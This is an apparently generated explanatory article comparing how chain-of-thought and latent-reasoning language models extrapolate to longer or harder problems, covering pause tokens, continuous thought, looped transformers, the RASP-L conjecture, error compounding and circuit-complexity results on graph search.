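# Length and difficulty extrapolation as a test of how explicit and latent reasoning models solve problems

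## What are reasoning regimes, and what counts as a larger problem?

Researchers test length and difficulty extrapolation by training a model on reasoning problems up to a certain size and then measuring its accuracy on bigger ones, such as longer sums or deeper searches. A model that has learned a general procedure should lose little accuracy, while one that has learned something narrower may lose most of it.

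Researchers use the test to compare language models that write out their reasoning as text before they answer (chain of thought) with models that do the intermediate work in internal vectors and print only the answer (latent reasoning). Differences between them may not show up in scores on familiar problems. In *Not All Thinking is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) trained five versions of one small network on the same search problems, and four of the five did well at the trained sizes. On longer searches their accuracies diverged, and the version that wrote out its steps was the least accurate.

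To interpret a result like that, we need to define two terms. A reasoning regime is the form a model's intermediate computation takes, and a "larger" problem can mean several different things.

### One forward pass

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single digits. Most language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier positions to each position's vector, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each vector separately. The vectors inside the stack are called hidden states. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) describe how a prompt of K tokens produces K hidden vectors in each layer, and how the next token depends on the last vector of the top layer.

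A forward pass is one trip through the model's layers. The model's design fixes the number of layers (four, in Cheng and Zhang's models), so it does not increase for harder questions. Most of the regimes below work around that limit. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) gives a general scheme in which the model produces an intermediate object r from a question q, then produces the answer from q and r together. The regimes differ in what r is.

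One small problem will serve for all of them:

"A is B. B is C. C is D. A is E. E is F. G is H. H is I. Is A a D or an I?"

The format follows ProsQA, a set of graph puzzles from *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024). Each letter is a node, each premise is a one-way edge, and following one edge is a hop. A is the root, and D and I are the two candidates. D is three hops from A, through B and C. E and F form a dead end, and I is on a chain that can't be reached from A.

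### The regimes

In direct answering there is no r. The model processes the premises and the question, then emits "A is D". Each word of the answer gets its own pass, but the number of passes is small and stays the same whether the path has three hops or twelve. Any tracing through B and C has to happen inside the layers.

A pause token is a blank input that has a learned vector but no meaning. Goyal and colleagues append M of them to the prompt, which gives every layer M more hidden vectors to work with, and ignore the model's output until the last one. The experimenter picks M. Goyal and colleagues tried 10 and 50 for each task, and Cheng and Zhang used six. With six, a reader of the example would see six identical blanks followed by "A is D".

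Blank tokens add parallel computation but not sequential depth. A later blank can draw on the hidden states of an earlier one, but information still only moves up the same fixed stack of layers, and a finished result never returns to the bottom for another pass. Parallel computation is enough for some tasks. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a small model could solve one such task perfectly with dots but failed without them. The task was to decide whether any three items in a list of digit strings sum to zero, digit by digit, modulo 10. Each dot can handle one pair, and the next layer can look for a third item to match. Work in which each step needs the previous step's result can't be divided this way. Although the tokens are blank as text, *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) recovered intermediate values from the hidden states at these positions in frontier-scale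 models.

Explicit chain of thought makes r a piece of writing. On the example, the model writes "A is B. B is C. C is D." and then "A is D". It appends each new token to the input and runs another pass on the longer sequence. Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, define it as

f(k+1) = f(k) · TF(f(k))

where f(k) is the sequence after k steps, TF(f(k)) is the token the transformer produces from it, and the dot means "followed by". Here a result does get back to the bottom of the stack, but only as one choice from a finite vocabulary. After "A is", the proof has to name B or E. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, put a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 numbers at about 41,000, though that figure measures storage, and nothing guarantees that a model uses it. The model's own output sets the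 number of steps: writing goes on until the answer appears, so a longer path can get a longer proof.

In internalised chain of thought, a model first learns to write its working in full, then keeps training as tokens are deleted from the front of that working, a few at a time (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024, *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*). In the paper's illustration, 12 × 34, the partial products 48 and 360 are removed digit by digit over six stages until the model goes straight from the question to 408. On the graph problem, "A is B" would go first and "C is D" last. At test time the model has no intermediate steps to pass information between, so its forward pass looks just like direct answering, and only the training history differs. That difference had a large effect on four-digit multiplication, where GPT-2 Small scored 29 percent after direct training and 100 percent after internalisation.

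Continuous thought keeps the feedback of a written chain and drops the writing. Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues, takes the top hidden state at the last position and feeds it in as the next input, where a token's vector would normally go:

z(t+1) = N(h(t))

Here h(t) is the top-layer hidden state after the model has taken in the thought z(t), and N is the model's final normalisation, which keeps the vector's size in bounds. The first thought comes from the last token of the question. Hao and colleagues tried both a trained classifier that decides when to stop and a constant number of thoughts. The two worked about equally well, so they used the constant. This allowance of thoughts, called the latent step budget, was six on ProsQA, whose longest proofs have six steps. Cheng and Zhang also used six, even on problems of up to twelve hops.

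In the example, each thought might hold a search frontier, the set of all nodes exactly d hops from the root. The frontiers are {B, E}, then {C, F}, then {D}. A vector can represent both nodes in a pair, whereas the written proof has to choose one. When Hao and colleagues made the model switch to text after one or two thoughts, its probabilities were spread over several possible next nodes. This suggests a frontier but doesn't establish one, because, as Cheng and Zhang point out, later studies found similar patterns in models with no feedback. The recurrence also doesn't require each thought to correspond to one hop.

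Continuous-thought models differ in how they are trained and in what information the answer stage can use. Hao and colleagues train theirs by replacing written steps with continuous thoughts in stages, whereas Cheng and Zhang train on answers alone. In Cheng and Zhang's "bottleneck" model, the answer stage has access only to the six thoughts, while in their other latent model it also has access to the question.

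A looped transformer feeds back more than one vector. The whole array of hidden states, one for each position in the text, goes through the same block of layers again:

h(r+1) = f(h(r))

where f is the block and r counts the loops. The sequence gets no longer, but the computation gets deeper. Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, describe such a model by two numbers, k layers looped L times: it has the depth of a kL-layer network and the parameters of a k-layer one. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, also re-enter the encoded question e at every loop, so that h(r+1) = f(e, h(r)). Their model has eight distinct layers, four of which repeat, and 32 loops therefore give it 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in effect. Whoever runs the model chooses the number of loops. Geiping and colleagues drew that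 number at random during training so that the model would tolerate the choice.

If each loop advanced the search by one hop, the hidden states would mark B and E as reachable after the first loop, C and F after the second, and D after the third. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (Chen, 2026) enforces roughly this pace in one graph task by letting each node attend only to itself and its neighbours. Without this restriction, a block could cover several hops in one loop, or none.

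### Ways a problem can grow

The example graph can grow in one respect and stay the same in others. The table counts every word and punctuation mark in the premises as a token.

| Version of the problem | Tokens in premises | Nodes | Hops from A to D | Branches leaving A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Premises reworded as "If X is A, then X is B." | 70 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| F moved onto the path, between C and D | 28 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
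| F attached directly to A | 28 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Unrelated chain added: "J is K. K is L." | 36 | 12 | 3 | 2 |

Only the third row requires a longer chain of inference. A model that fails on the second or last row has trouble with long inputs or irrelevant material, but its search procedure may still work.

Some experiments separate these axes. In Cheng and Zhang's harder test set, every graph has 28 nodes and 38 edges while the path grows from seven hops to twelve. However, each half of the graph has only 14 nodes, so a longer path leaves fewer nodes for false trails. Six are left at seven hops and one at twelve. In Saunshi and colleagues' p-hop task, the model gets a string of 256 letters. It must jump back to an earlier occurrence of the current letter, move to the letter after it, and repeat this p times. The string stays the same length when p rises from 16 to 32.

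Even hop count can be a misleading measure of difficulty. Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, grade their graph problems by lookahead, the number of steps a search must go before it can tell the right first move from the wrong ones. In the example, the path to D has three hops, but the lookahead is two because the branch through E ends at F. They also use star-shaped graphs, which have several spokes of equal length around a centre, and vary the number of spokes separately from their length.

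In arithmetic, adding digits increases both the length of the input and the amount of work, but at different rates. In Deng and colleagues' data, going from four-digit to nine-digit multiplication lengthens the question from 9 tokens to 19 and the written working from 46 to 246.

The number of sequential steps also depends on the method. Xu and Sato treat a computation as a graph of operations and distinguish its size, the number of nodes, from its depth, the longest path from input to output. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, which form a chain of seven steps if done left to right but only three rounds if done in parallel pairs. So "a seven-step problem" may describe the written solution in the training data rather than the number of sequential steps a latent model needs.

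### Position, training range and shortcuts

Attention compares the contents of vectors but not their positions, so without positional encoding "A is B" and "B is A" would be hard to tell apart. Some models give each position its own code, while others use a relative scheme such as rotary encoding, which makes the match between two tokens depend on how far apart they are. A longer input can contain positions or distances that never occurred in training, so a model may fail on it because of the encoding rather than its reasoning. Looped models can also have a depth embedding, which marks the current loop. Chen uses one. Geiping and colleagues tried something similar but dropped it because their models could not extrapolate to other loop counts.

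A test problem is in-distribution when it comes from the same range of sizes and structures as the training problems, even if that exact problem is new. Extrapolation is performance on problems outside that range. The boundary is not sharp, because a model can also fail on problems inside the range that were rare in training. Saparov and colleagues trained one model on randomly generated graphs, most of which need a lookahead of one or two. The training data included graphs that need a lookahead of five, but they were so rare that the model did badly on them.

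High accuracy inside the range can also come from a shortcut, a rule that exploits some correlation to give right answers there without solving the problem. In the example graph, D ends a chain of three hops and I ends a chain of two, so "pick the candidate on the longer chain" gives the right answer without using A. If every training graph had this shape, a model could learn the rule and score perfectly. But if the question were whether G is a D or an I, the rule would still give D, which is wrong. Cheng and Zhang's harder test graphs rule out this shortcut because both candidates sit at the ends of equally long paths, but their training graphs still allowed others based on the number of edges entering and leaving certain nodes.

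## Why would larger problems reveal which algorithm a model learned?

On graphs shaped like the example, "pick the candidate on the longer chain" gives the same answers as a real search from A, so a test set of similar graphs can't separate the two. The argument for testing on larger problems starts from this:

1. Many procedures give right answers on problems of the trained sizes.
2. On larger problems, those procedures give different answers.
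3. So accuracy on larger problems is evidence about which procedure the model learned.

The argument that larger problems reveal which algorithm a model learned is mostly sound. But some algorithms give the same answers however large the problem, or differ only on very large ones. A model's failure on larger problems is also much weaker evidence of which algorithm it learned than its success.

### Many procedures fit the same small problems

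Xiao and Liu (2024), in *A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason*, proved an extreme version of this claim. If the training data omit some of the possible inputs to a reasoning step, there is a function that matches the data perfectly and gets every omitted input wrong. If there are infinitely many possible inputs, then for any number n, there is a function that matches the data and gets n inputs wrong. This proves only that such functions exist, and training might never find them.

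Experiments show that the same training learns different functions when repeated with different random seeds, which set chance features of a run such as the starting weights. In *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models* (2018), fifty networks all scored above 99 percent on the standard test set, but their scores on longer inputs had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds on addition problems up to length 35 and tested them at length 40. At many model sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one with high accuracy and one with low. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), some of the ten runs were nearly perfect at 100-digit addition, while others were far less accurate.

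Two runs of the same reasoning regime can learn different algorithms, so a curve averaged over seeds can mislead. If half the runs score 100 percent on larger problems and half score zero, the average is 50 percent, though no run scored close to that. It may also be wrong to ask which single algorithm a regime learns.

### Where the procedures come apart

Some procedures give the same answers however long the problem is. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to work out the final order of a few objects after a series of rearrangements. One method applies the rearrangements from left to right, and another combines neighbours in parallel pairs, as with the eight-number sum. Both are correct at every length, so their answers can't distinguish them. They differ only in the depth they need. If each layer does one round of work, twelve layers can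 handle 12 rearrangements with the first method and 4,096 with the second.

The models learned one of two methods, neither of them sequential, and sometimes which one they learned depended only on the order of the training data. Some models combined neighbours as just described. Others first worked out whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which is easy, and then worked out the rest. Accuracy was perfect up to about the trained length of 100 and then dropped steeply. Models that used the odd-or-even method still got that part of the answer right at lengths where the full answer was already wrong, while in the other models both failed at the same length. Li and colleagues could therefore tell the methods apart by scoring the odd-or-even part separately, and probes of the hidden states agreed with the result.

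Other procedures do give different answers, but possibly only on very long inputs. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) studied C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting that closely matches what transformers can compute. They proved that no computable formula can take the size of two C-RASP programs and give an input length by which they must have disagreed, if they ever do. This holds even for programs with only two layers. The proof encodes equations as C-RASP programs, so a formula for the length would also decide which equations have whole-number solutions, and no algorithm can do that. For one-layer programs, *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a bound that grows with the square of the largest constant in the program. For transformers that compute at a fixed numerical precision, Yang and colleagues found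 a bound that is exponential in the size of the program.

These are worst cases and don't show that trained models end up with such awkward pairs, but they mean that a test at twice the training length gives no general guarantee.

A more common flaw is that the larger problems lack the feature on which the procedures disagree. When two long random numbers are added, for example, carries rarely travel far, so a model that looks only a few digits to the right will usually find the correct carry. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, therefore tested models on both random sums and sums with the longest possible carry chain, such as 381 + 619 = 1000. All the models had index hints, which are letters that mark matching digits. Models that wrote the answer from the left and models that wrote it from the right both coped with longer random sums, but only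 those that wrote from the right coped with longer numbers when the carry chains were long. Random sums alone would have suggested that both had learned a general method for addition.

### What accuracy curve each procedure predicts

Suppose an experimenter plots accuracy against the number of steps a problem needs. The candidate procedures predict different curves:

| Procedure | New problems of trained sizes | Larger problems |
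|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of stored answers | Near chance, unless training covered almost every case | Chance |
| Shortcut | High | Depends on how often its cue still points to the right answer |
| Fixed-depth circuit | High | High up to a cutoff, then a steep drop |
| Exact iterative procedure | Perfect | Perfect, if the number of steps can grow |
| Iterative procedure with a small error per step | Slightly below perfect | Smooth decline |

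A lookup table is easy to rule out because it fails on new problems even at familiar sizes. Shortcuts are harder to recognise because how their accuracy changes with problem size depends on the test set. "Pick the longer chain" scores 100 percent when the right chain is always longer, about 50 percent when both chains are the same length, and zero when the wrong chain is always longer. Another shortcut might work for chains with an odd number of operations and fail for those with an even number.

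A fixed-depth circuit does the whole computation in a set number of layers, so the problem length at which it starts to fail should show how much each layer covers. On a simple chain, a four-layer model that followed one hop per layer would stop at four hops, while one that doubled its reach in every layer would stop at sixteen. But a model may fail well before it runs out of layers. Li and colleagues' basic model has twelve layers, ideally enough for thousands of rearrangements, yet its accuracy collapsed near the trained length. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) reports that shallow solutions to tasks with many sequential steps were similarly fragile, with accuracy falling sharply when the test inputs came from a different distribution. When the model wrote down each intermediate state and its attention favoured recent tokens, it learned a step-by-step solution that remained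 accurate on such inputs.

An exact iterative procedure extrapolates because its steps don't get bigger as the problem grows. In Xiao and Liu's account, the model learns a finite table for one step and a rule for which items to process next, so a longer problem only requires using the table more times. But if the experimenter fixes the number of steps, the accuracy curve will also have a cutoff. For example, a continuous-thought model that makes one hop per thought and is limited to six thoughts will fail at seven hops, just as a fixed-depth circuit might.

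### How small errors add up

Now suppose that a model runs the right procedure but gets each step right only with probability p. If errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, it completes n steps correctly with probability

p^n

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula and spell out the assumptions behind it. It gives the exact-match accuracy, which counts an answer only if all of it is right. On a question with two candidates, a failed run can still be lucky. If it guesses at random, accuracy is

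p^n + (1 − p^n)/2

| Accuracy per step | Type of score | 3 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Exact match | 97.0% | 94.1% | 88.6% |
| 0.99 | Two-choice | 98.5% | 97.1% | 94.3% |
| 0.95 | Exact match | 85.7% | 73.5% | 54.0% |
| 0.95 | Two-choice | 92.9% | 86.8% | 77.0% |

Neither a decline in accuracy on larger problems nor a widening gap between two models proves that their algorithms differ. Suppose two models run the same procedure, but one has an accuracy of 0.99 per step and the other 0.95. On questions with two candidates, their scores are within six points of each other at three steps and seventeen points apart at twelve. The larger gap could be mistaken for evidence that only one of them had learned to search.

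If each step is independently correct with probability p, the success rate falls to s after about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. A model with p = 0.95 gets half its chains right at around 14 steps, one with p = 0.99 at around 69, and one with p = 0.999 at around 693. A training regime that reduces errors per step to a fifth therefore lets a model solve chains about five times as long at the same success rate, with no change of method.

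If each of n steps succeeds independently with the same probability p, the logarithm of exact-match accuracy falls in a straight line as n grows, so accuracy that stays flat and then collapses doesn't fit this model. For two-choice questions with accuracy A, correcting for guessing gives p^n = 2A − 1, so doubling the number of steps should square 2A − 1.

Real models' accuracy often falls faster with length than a constant error rate would predict. *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark in which models write out long procedures, used accuracy at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens to predict accuracy at greater lengths, assuming a constant error rate. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the prediction on two tasks, but most results at greater lengths were worse than predicted.

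Sinha and colleagues looked for the cause with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigns numbers to five-letter words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then edited the conversation history to contain a chosen share of wrong totals. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, which shows that seeing their own mistakes led the models to make more. This did not happen with "thinking" models, which reason in text before they answer.

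They conclude that such failures are errors in execution and shouldn't be read as an inability to reason. That seems right for this task, where the models were given the plan. It is less clear when a model has to find the plan itself. If its steps become less reliable as the problem grows, whether it still has "the same algorithm" depends partly on how we define the term.

Evidence from AI agents is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 attempts at tasks by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks but only 22.2 percent of tasks about four times as long, where the formula predicts 33.0 percent. Averaged over all ten models, however, success fell from 76.3 to 50.5 percent, while the formula predicts about 34 percent. An average over such different models can hide steep falls in some of them, but this one doesn't support the idea that success always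 falls faster than the formula predicts.

What counts as a step is also an open question. Arbuzov, Dong and Bei (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that only 5 to 10 percent of tokens depend on distant context, and that most of the risk of error lies in a few decisions. If so, n should be the number of those decisions, and accuracy may fall slowly or level off as the text grows. In a graph search, a hop with only one way forward carries little risk. Many hops on Cheng and Zhang's longest paths may be of this kind, since those paths have few false trails around them.

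### Why success is better evidence than failure

The strength of a result as evidence depends on how much more likely it is under one procedure than under another:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | procedure A) / P(result | procedure B)

A general procedure is likely to reach near-perfect exact-match accuracy at several times the trained length, and a shortcut tied to the trained sizes is very unlikely to, so such a result strongly favours the general procedure. A middling score may favour neither. For example, a score of 77 out of 100 on twelve-step, two-choice questions rules out pure guessing, but both an iterative procedure with 95 percent accuracy per step and a shortcut whose cue is right 77 percent of the time would be expected to get it.

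Failure on larger problems is weak evidence that a model learned the wrong procedure, because a model with the right one can fail for many other reasons. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied a one-layer transformer that applies a series of operations and writes out each intermediate state. They proved that ordinary training teaches it to do this for two families of operations. In the first family, only one operation leads from any given state to any other, and the model extrapolates to much longer problems. In the second, many operations lead from one state to the same next state, and the model extrapolates only by a constant factor. It still works step by step, but some of its attention goes to irrelevant parts of the text, so on long problems it no longer reliably finds the operation it needs.

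Latent models have their own execution problems. *PAR* (2026) identifies two in looped transformers. The scale of the hidden state can drift over successive loops, and the loops may not line up with the steps of the task. Even when a model was trained to produce the right intermediate state at each loop, accuracy fell a short way beyond the training range unless the method also kept the size of the hidden vectors steady. The test format, including unfamiliar positions, can also cause failures.

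Success is also limited evidence, because it rules out only the shortcuts that would have failed on that particular test, as the random sums show, and can't distinguish between exact procedures that always give the same answers. In *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026), for instance, blocking the state that a recurrent model carries forward cut accuracy at length 80 from about 74 to 20 percent. This shows that the model needs the state, but not how the model updates it.

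### The RASP-L conjecture

Zhou and colleagues proposed that when many procedures fit the training data, training tends to find the one that is simplest for a transformer. They measured simplicity in RASP-L, a restricted form of an earlier programming language called RASP. Each line of a RASP-L program corresponds to at most one transformer layer. A program can transform each item in a sequence separately, or collect information from earlier items as attention does. It can compare positions and move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

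Their conjecture is that a transformer is likely to extrapolate on a task under three conditions:

- **Realizability:** one transformer, with one set of weights, can give the right next token at every length.
- **Simplicity:** a short RASP-L program does the same.
- **Diversity:** the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

Counting from one number to another meets all three conditions. The program finds the two endpoints, reads the last number written, stops if it equals the upper endpoint, and otherwise writes the next number. Models trained on counts of up to 50 numbers were nearly perfect on counts of 100. Models trained on examples of a single length did not extrapolate, because a shortcut was enough to solve those examples.

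The conjecture also fit the results on the other tasks. Models extrapolated on sorting, finding the most frequent item and copying strings without repeated symbols, all of which have short programs. They failed on copying strings with repeated symbols, ordinary addition and parity, the task of determining whether a string of bits has an odd or even number of ones. On addition and parity, they did no better than chance on inputs only five tokens longer than the training inputs.

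Zhou and colleagues then changed the tasks to see whether the results would change too. For parity, they had the model write a running odd-or-even tally, with index hints to help it keep its place. Each new token then required only a simple update, and every model trained on up to 40 bits solved 50-bit inputs perfectly. Writing out the steps for finding the most frequent item made extrapolation worse, because the steps were harder to produce than the answer. On this account, explicit chain of thought helps a model extrapolate when it makes each token easier to compute, and can hurt otherwise.

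The conjecture is about when models extrapolate. Zhou and colleagues call it "phenomenological" and don't claim that a trained model's weights resemble the RASP-L program. A model that extrapolates well may therefore be running a different procedure that gives the same results.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) later made the idea precise in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. They replaced RASP-L with an extended form of C-RASP and proved that an idealised learner will extrapolate on any task with a program in that language, once its training inputs are long enough. This learner sees every input up to some length and chooses the simplest transformer that fits, but the proof doesn't establish what length is enough. They also trained ordinary models on 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise.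 They had found programs for 13 of these and proved that the other four had none. Models trained on strings of up to 50 symbols extrapolated to strings of 101–150 symbols on the 13 and failed on the other four.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) extended this to an exact test for every regular language. The test distinguishes tasks that look almost the same. For example, one language consists of any sequence of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and another of any sequence of "ab" and "aabb", but accuracy on longer strings differs sharply between them.

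However, models can fail to extrapolate on a task even when a C-RASP program for it exists. For any fixed k, C-RASP can express parity on strings with at most k ones, so models should extrapolate on this task, but in experiments they fail even when k is only 50. Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, attribute this to the amount of training data required. Their bound on the number of training examples is exponential in the size of the program, and for this task it grows exponentially with k. Checking that a string has more than k ones takes a much smaller program, and models extrapolate much better on it. Program length therefore matters, as the word "short" in the original conjecture implied, although the guarantee in the limit does not depend on it. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) leaves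 open whether there are practical bounds for any natural class between fixed-precision transformers and full C-RASP.

With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation, which many researchers took to explain why chain of thought works, but this doesn't guarantee that it will extrapolate to larger problems. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) showed that with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, extrapolation is guaranteed only for problems in TC⁰, the class that constant-depth circuits can solve. A transformer can already express many of these without written steps. The limit disappears if the vocabulary grows with the problem, so that every memory location has its own label, and if the written steps record each change of value. The labels generalise the index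 hints in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

RASP-L has no loops, so the conjecture applies to direct answers and to each token of a written reasoning chain. It makes no direct prediction about models that feed their hidden states back in as input.

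## How many steps should each regime need as problems grow?

Theorems from complexity theory predict how many steps a model needs, including models that feed their hidden states back in. The number can differ greatly between latent and explicit reasoning. On one problem below, a latent model can finish in about ten iterations, while the corresponding explicit method takes about a thousand written steps.

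### Size and depth

Consider the expression

((1 + 2) × (3 + 1)) − ((4 + 1) × (2 + 0))

It has eight inputs and seven operations. Like the eight-number sum, it takes seven steps if the operations run one at a time, but only three rounds if independent operations run together: first the four additions, then the two multiplications, then the subtraction.

As a computation graph, this expression has a size of 15 (eight inputs plus seven operations) and a depth of 3. Doubling the number of inputs adds eight operations but increases the depth by only one. A balanced expression with 1,024 inputs has 1,023 operations and a depth of 10.

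Xu and Sato proved that chain of thought can evaluate a computation graph in a number of steps proportional to its size, and that continuous-thought and looped models can do so in a number of iterations proportional to its depth. Their proofs build the models by hand. In the chain-of-thought model, each token records one node's value. To produce that token, attention looks up the node's inputs among the earlier tokens and the feed-forward layers apply the operation. In the latent models, attention gathers all the inputs into one long vector with a slot for every node. The feed-forward layers have a separate block of weights for each node, so one pass fills every slot whose inputs are ready. For the expression above, the first pass fills four slots, the second fills two and the third fills one.

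The latent model needs more width to be faster. Its number of parameters grows with the size of the graph, while the written version needs only enough parameters to compute the individual operations. A loop also takes more arithmetic than a token because it recomputes every position. Xu and Sato still count one loop as one token because, they argue, the two take a similar amount of time on modern hardware, which spends much of the time for each token waiting for memory.

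### When written steps provably fall short

These results show only how many steps are enough. Showing that latent reasoning has an advantage also requires proving that chain of thought can't do as well with the same number of steps. Xu and Sato proved this for step counts that grow like a power of log n, where n is the length of the input.

The proof uses the circuit classes TC⁰, TC¹, TC² and so on. A problem is in TCᵏ if circuits of reasonable size can solve it with depth proportional to (log n)ᵏ. Transformers without written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, the constant-depth class. Latent models with (log n)ᵏ iterations can solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while chain of thought with (log n)ᵏ steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. The proof of the chain-of-thought limit divides the chain into blocks of log n tokens. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that writes log n tokens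 can still solve only problems in TC⁰, so each block is equivalent to a constant-depth circuit. Stacking the (log n)ᵏ⁻¹ blocks gives a circuit in TCᵏ⁻¹. Latent models can therefore solve more problems with the same number of steps, provided that TCᵏ⁻¹ and TCᵏ are different classes, as complexity theorists generally assume.

Graph search is one problem on which the regimes differ. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed that a transformer can decide whether two nodes are connected in an input of length n if it repeats its layers a number of times proportional to log n. The number of written steps would have to grow faster than log n. The result also implies that a model answering directly, with a fixed stack of d layers, can handle inputs up to a length exponential in d. The same should hold for internalised chain of thought, which has the same forward pass.

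Chain of thought catches up when it gets more steps. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a logarithmic number of written steps adds little, but a polynomial number lets a transformer solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that looped models whose loops grow only as a power of log n are limited to problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. Some problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary circuit, probably can't be parallelised like this. A looped model can still solve them if it runs as many loops as the chain has tokens, because Saunshi and colleagues showed that it can then simulate the chain, but it no longer saves any steps.

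That simulation assumes that the chain is deterministic. A model that samples its written tokens at random can also run randomised algorithms, and Xu and Sato proved that this gives chain of thought an advantage. For example, to estimate how many settings of the variables make a formula like "(x and y) or (z and not w)" true, a written chain can draw random settings, record which ones work and estimate the total from the share that do. A latent model can't do this because it draws nothing at random until it emits an output token. If some counting problems have fast randomised approximations but no fast deterministic ones, chain of thought can approximate those counts in polynomially many steps and latent reasoning can't. The proof wouldn't apply to a latent model that received random noise as input. The advantage also matters little for questions with one right answer, such as whether A is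 a D or an I.

### Accuracy with different step budgets

To test the theory, Xu and Sato trained small models with one or two layers on four tasks that parallelise well. For latent reasoning they used looped models, which they found easier to train than Coconut. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Step budget | Combining 64 rearrangements | Connectivity, 32 nodes | Arithmetic expressions | Edit distance |
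|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 loops | 0.8 | 80.8 | 43.7 | 57.3 |
| 4 loops | 0.8 | 95.8 | 99.4 | 72.9 |
| 6 loops | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 |
| 8 loops | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.7 | 90.7 |
| 8 written steps | 0.8 | 81.0 | 47.3 | 76.5 |
| 16 written steps | 0.8 | 81.4 | 47.6 | 80.9 |
| 32 written steps | 100.0 | 88.2 | 48.2 | 87.5 |
| 64 written steps | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.5 | 94.8 |

The rearrangement task fits the theory best. Combining 64 rearrangements in pairs takes log₂ 64 = 6 rounds, and accuracy rises from 0.8 percent with four loops to 100 percent with six. (If the rearrangements are of five objects, there are 120 possible answers, so guessing would give 0.8 percent.) On arithmetic and edit distance, the looped models were tested on larger problems than chain of thought was, size 32 against 16. Even so, four loops beat 64 written steps on arithmetic. Xu and Sato also varied the problem size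 for arithmetic and connectivity, and found that the number of loops needed for high accuracy grew only logarithmically.

The scores for short written chains are weaker evidence. Xu and Sato made eight-step chains from the full written solution, either by keeping evenly spaced steps or by gradually deleting steps during training, and reported the better result. These shortened chains had low accuracy, but a chain designed to be short might work. Xu and Sato also trained the looped models with a curriculum of gradually larger problems on every task except edit distance.

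### How one vector can hold a search

Xu and Sato's construction works for any computation graph, but it encodes that graph in the weights. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave a more efficient construction for graph reachability, the task in ProsQA. They proved that a two-layer transformer can solve it with D continuous thoughts, where D is the graph's diameter, the most hops needed to get from any node to another it can reach. The best construction they knew of for written steps in a fixed-depth model (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) takes O(n²) steps for n nodes.

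In Zhu and colleagues' construction, every node v has its own vector u(v), which has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. After c thoughts, the hidden state is

t(c) = (1/√|V(c)|) × the sum of u(v) over all nodes v in V(c)

where V(c) is the set of nodes within c hops of the root, and |V(c)| is how many there are. In the example graph, the search begins with u(A), and the first thought is

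t(1) = (u(A) + u(B) + u(E)) / √3

Adding the vectors loses no information because they are at right angles to each other. The dot product of t(1) with u(B) is 1/√3, or about 0.58, and with u(C) it is zero, which shows that the search has reached B but not C.

Each thought extends the set by one hop:

1. In the first layer, a marker at the end of each edge copies the edge's two nodes. The marker for "A is B" then holds A as its source and B as its target.
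2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to the edges whose source is in its set and adds their targets. From {A, B, E}, the matching edges are A to B, A to E, B to C and E to F, so C and F join the set.
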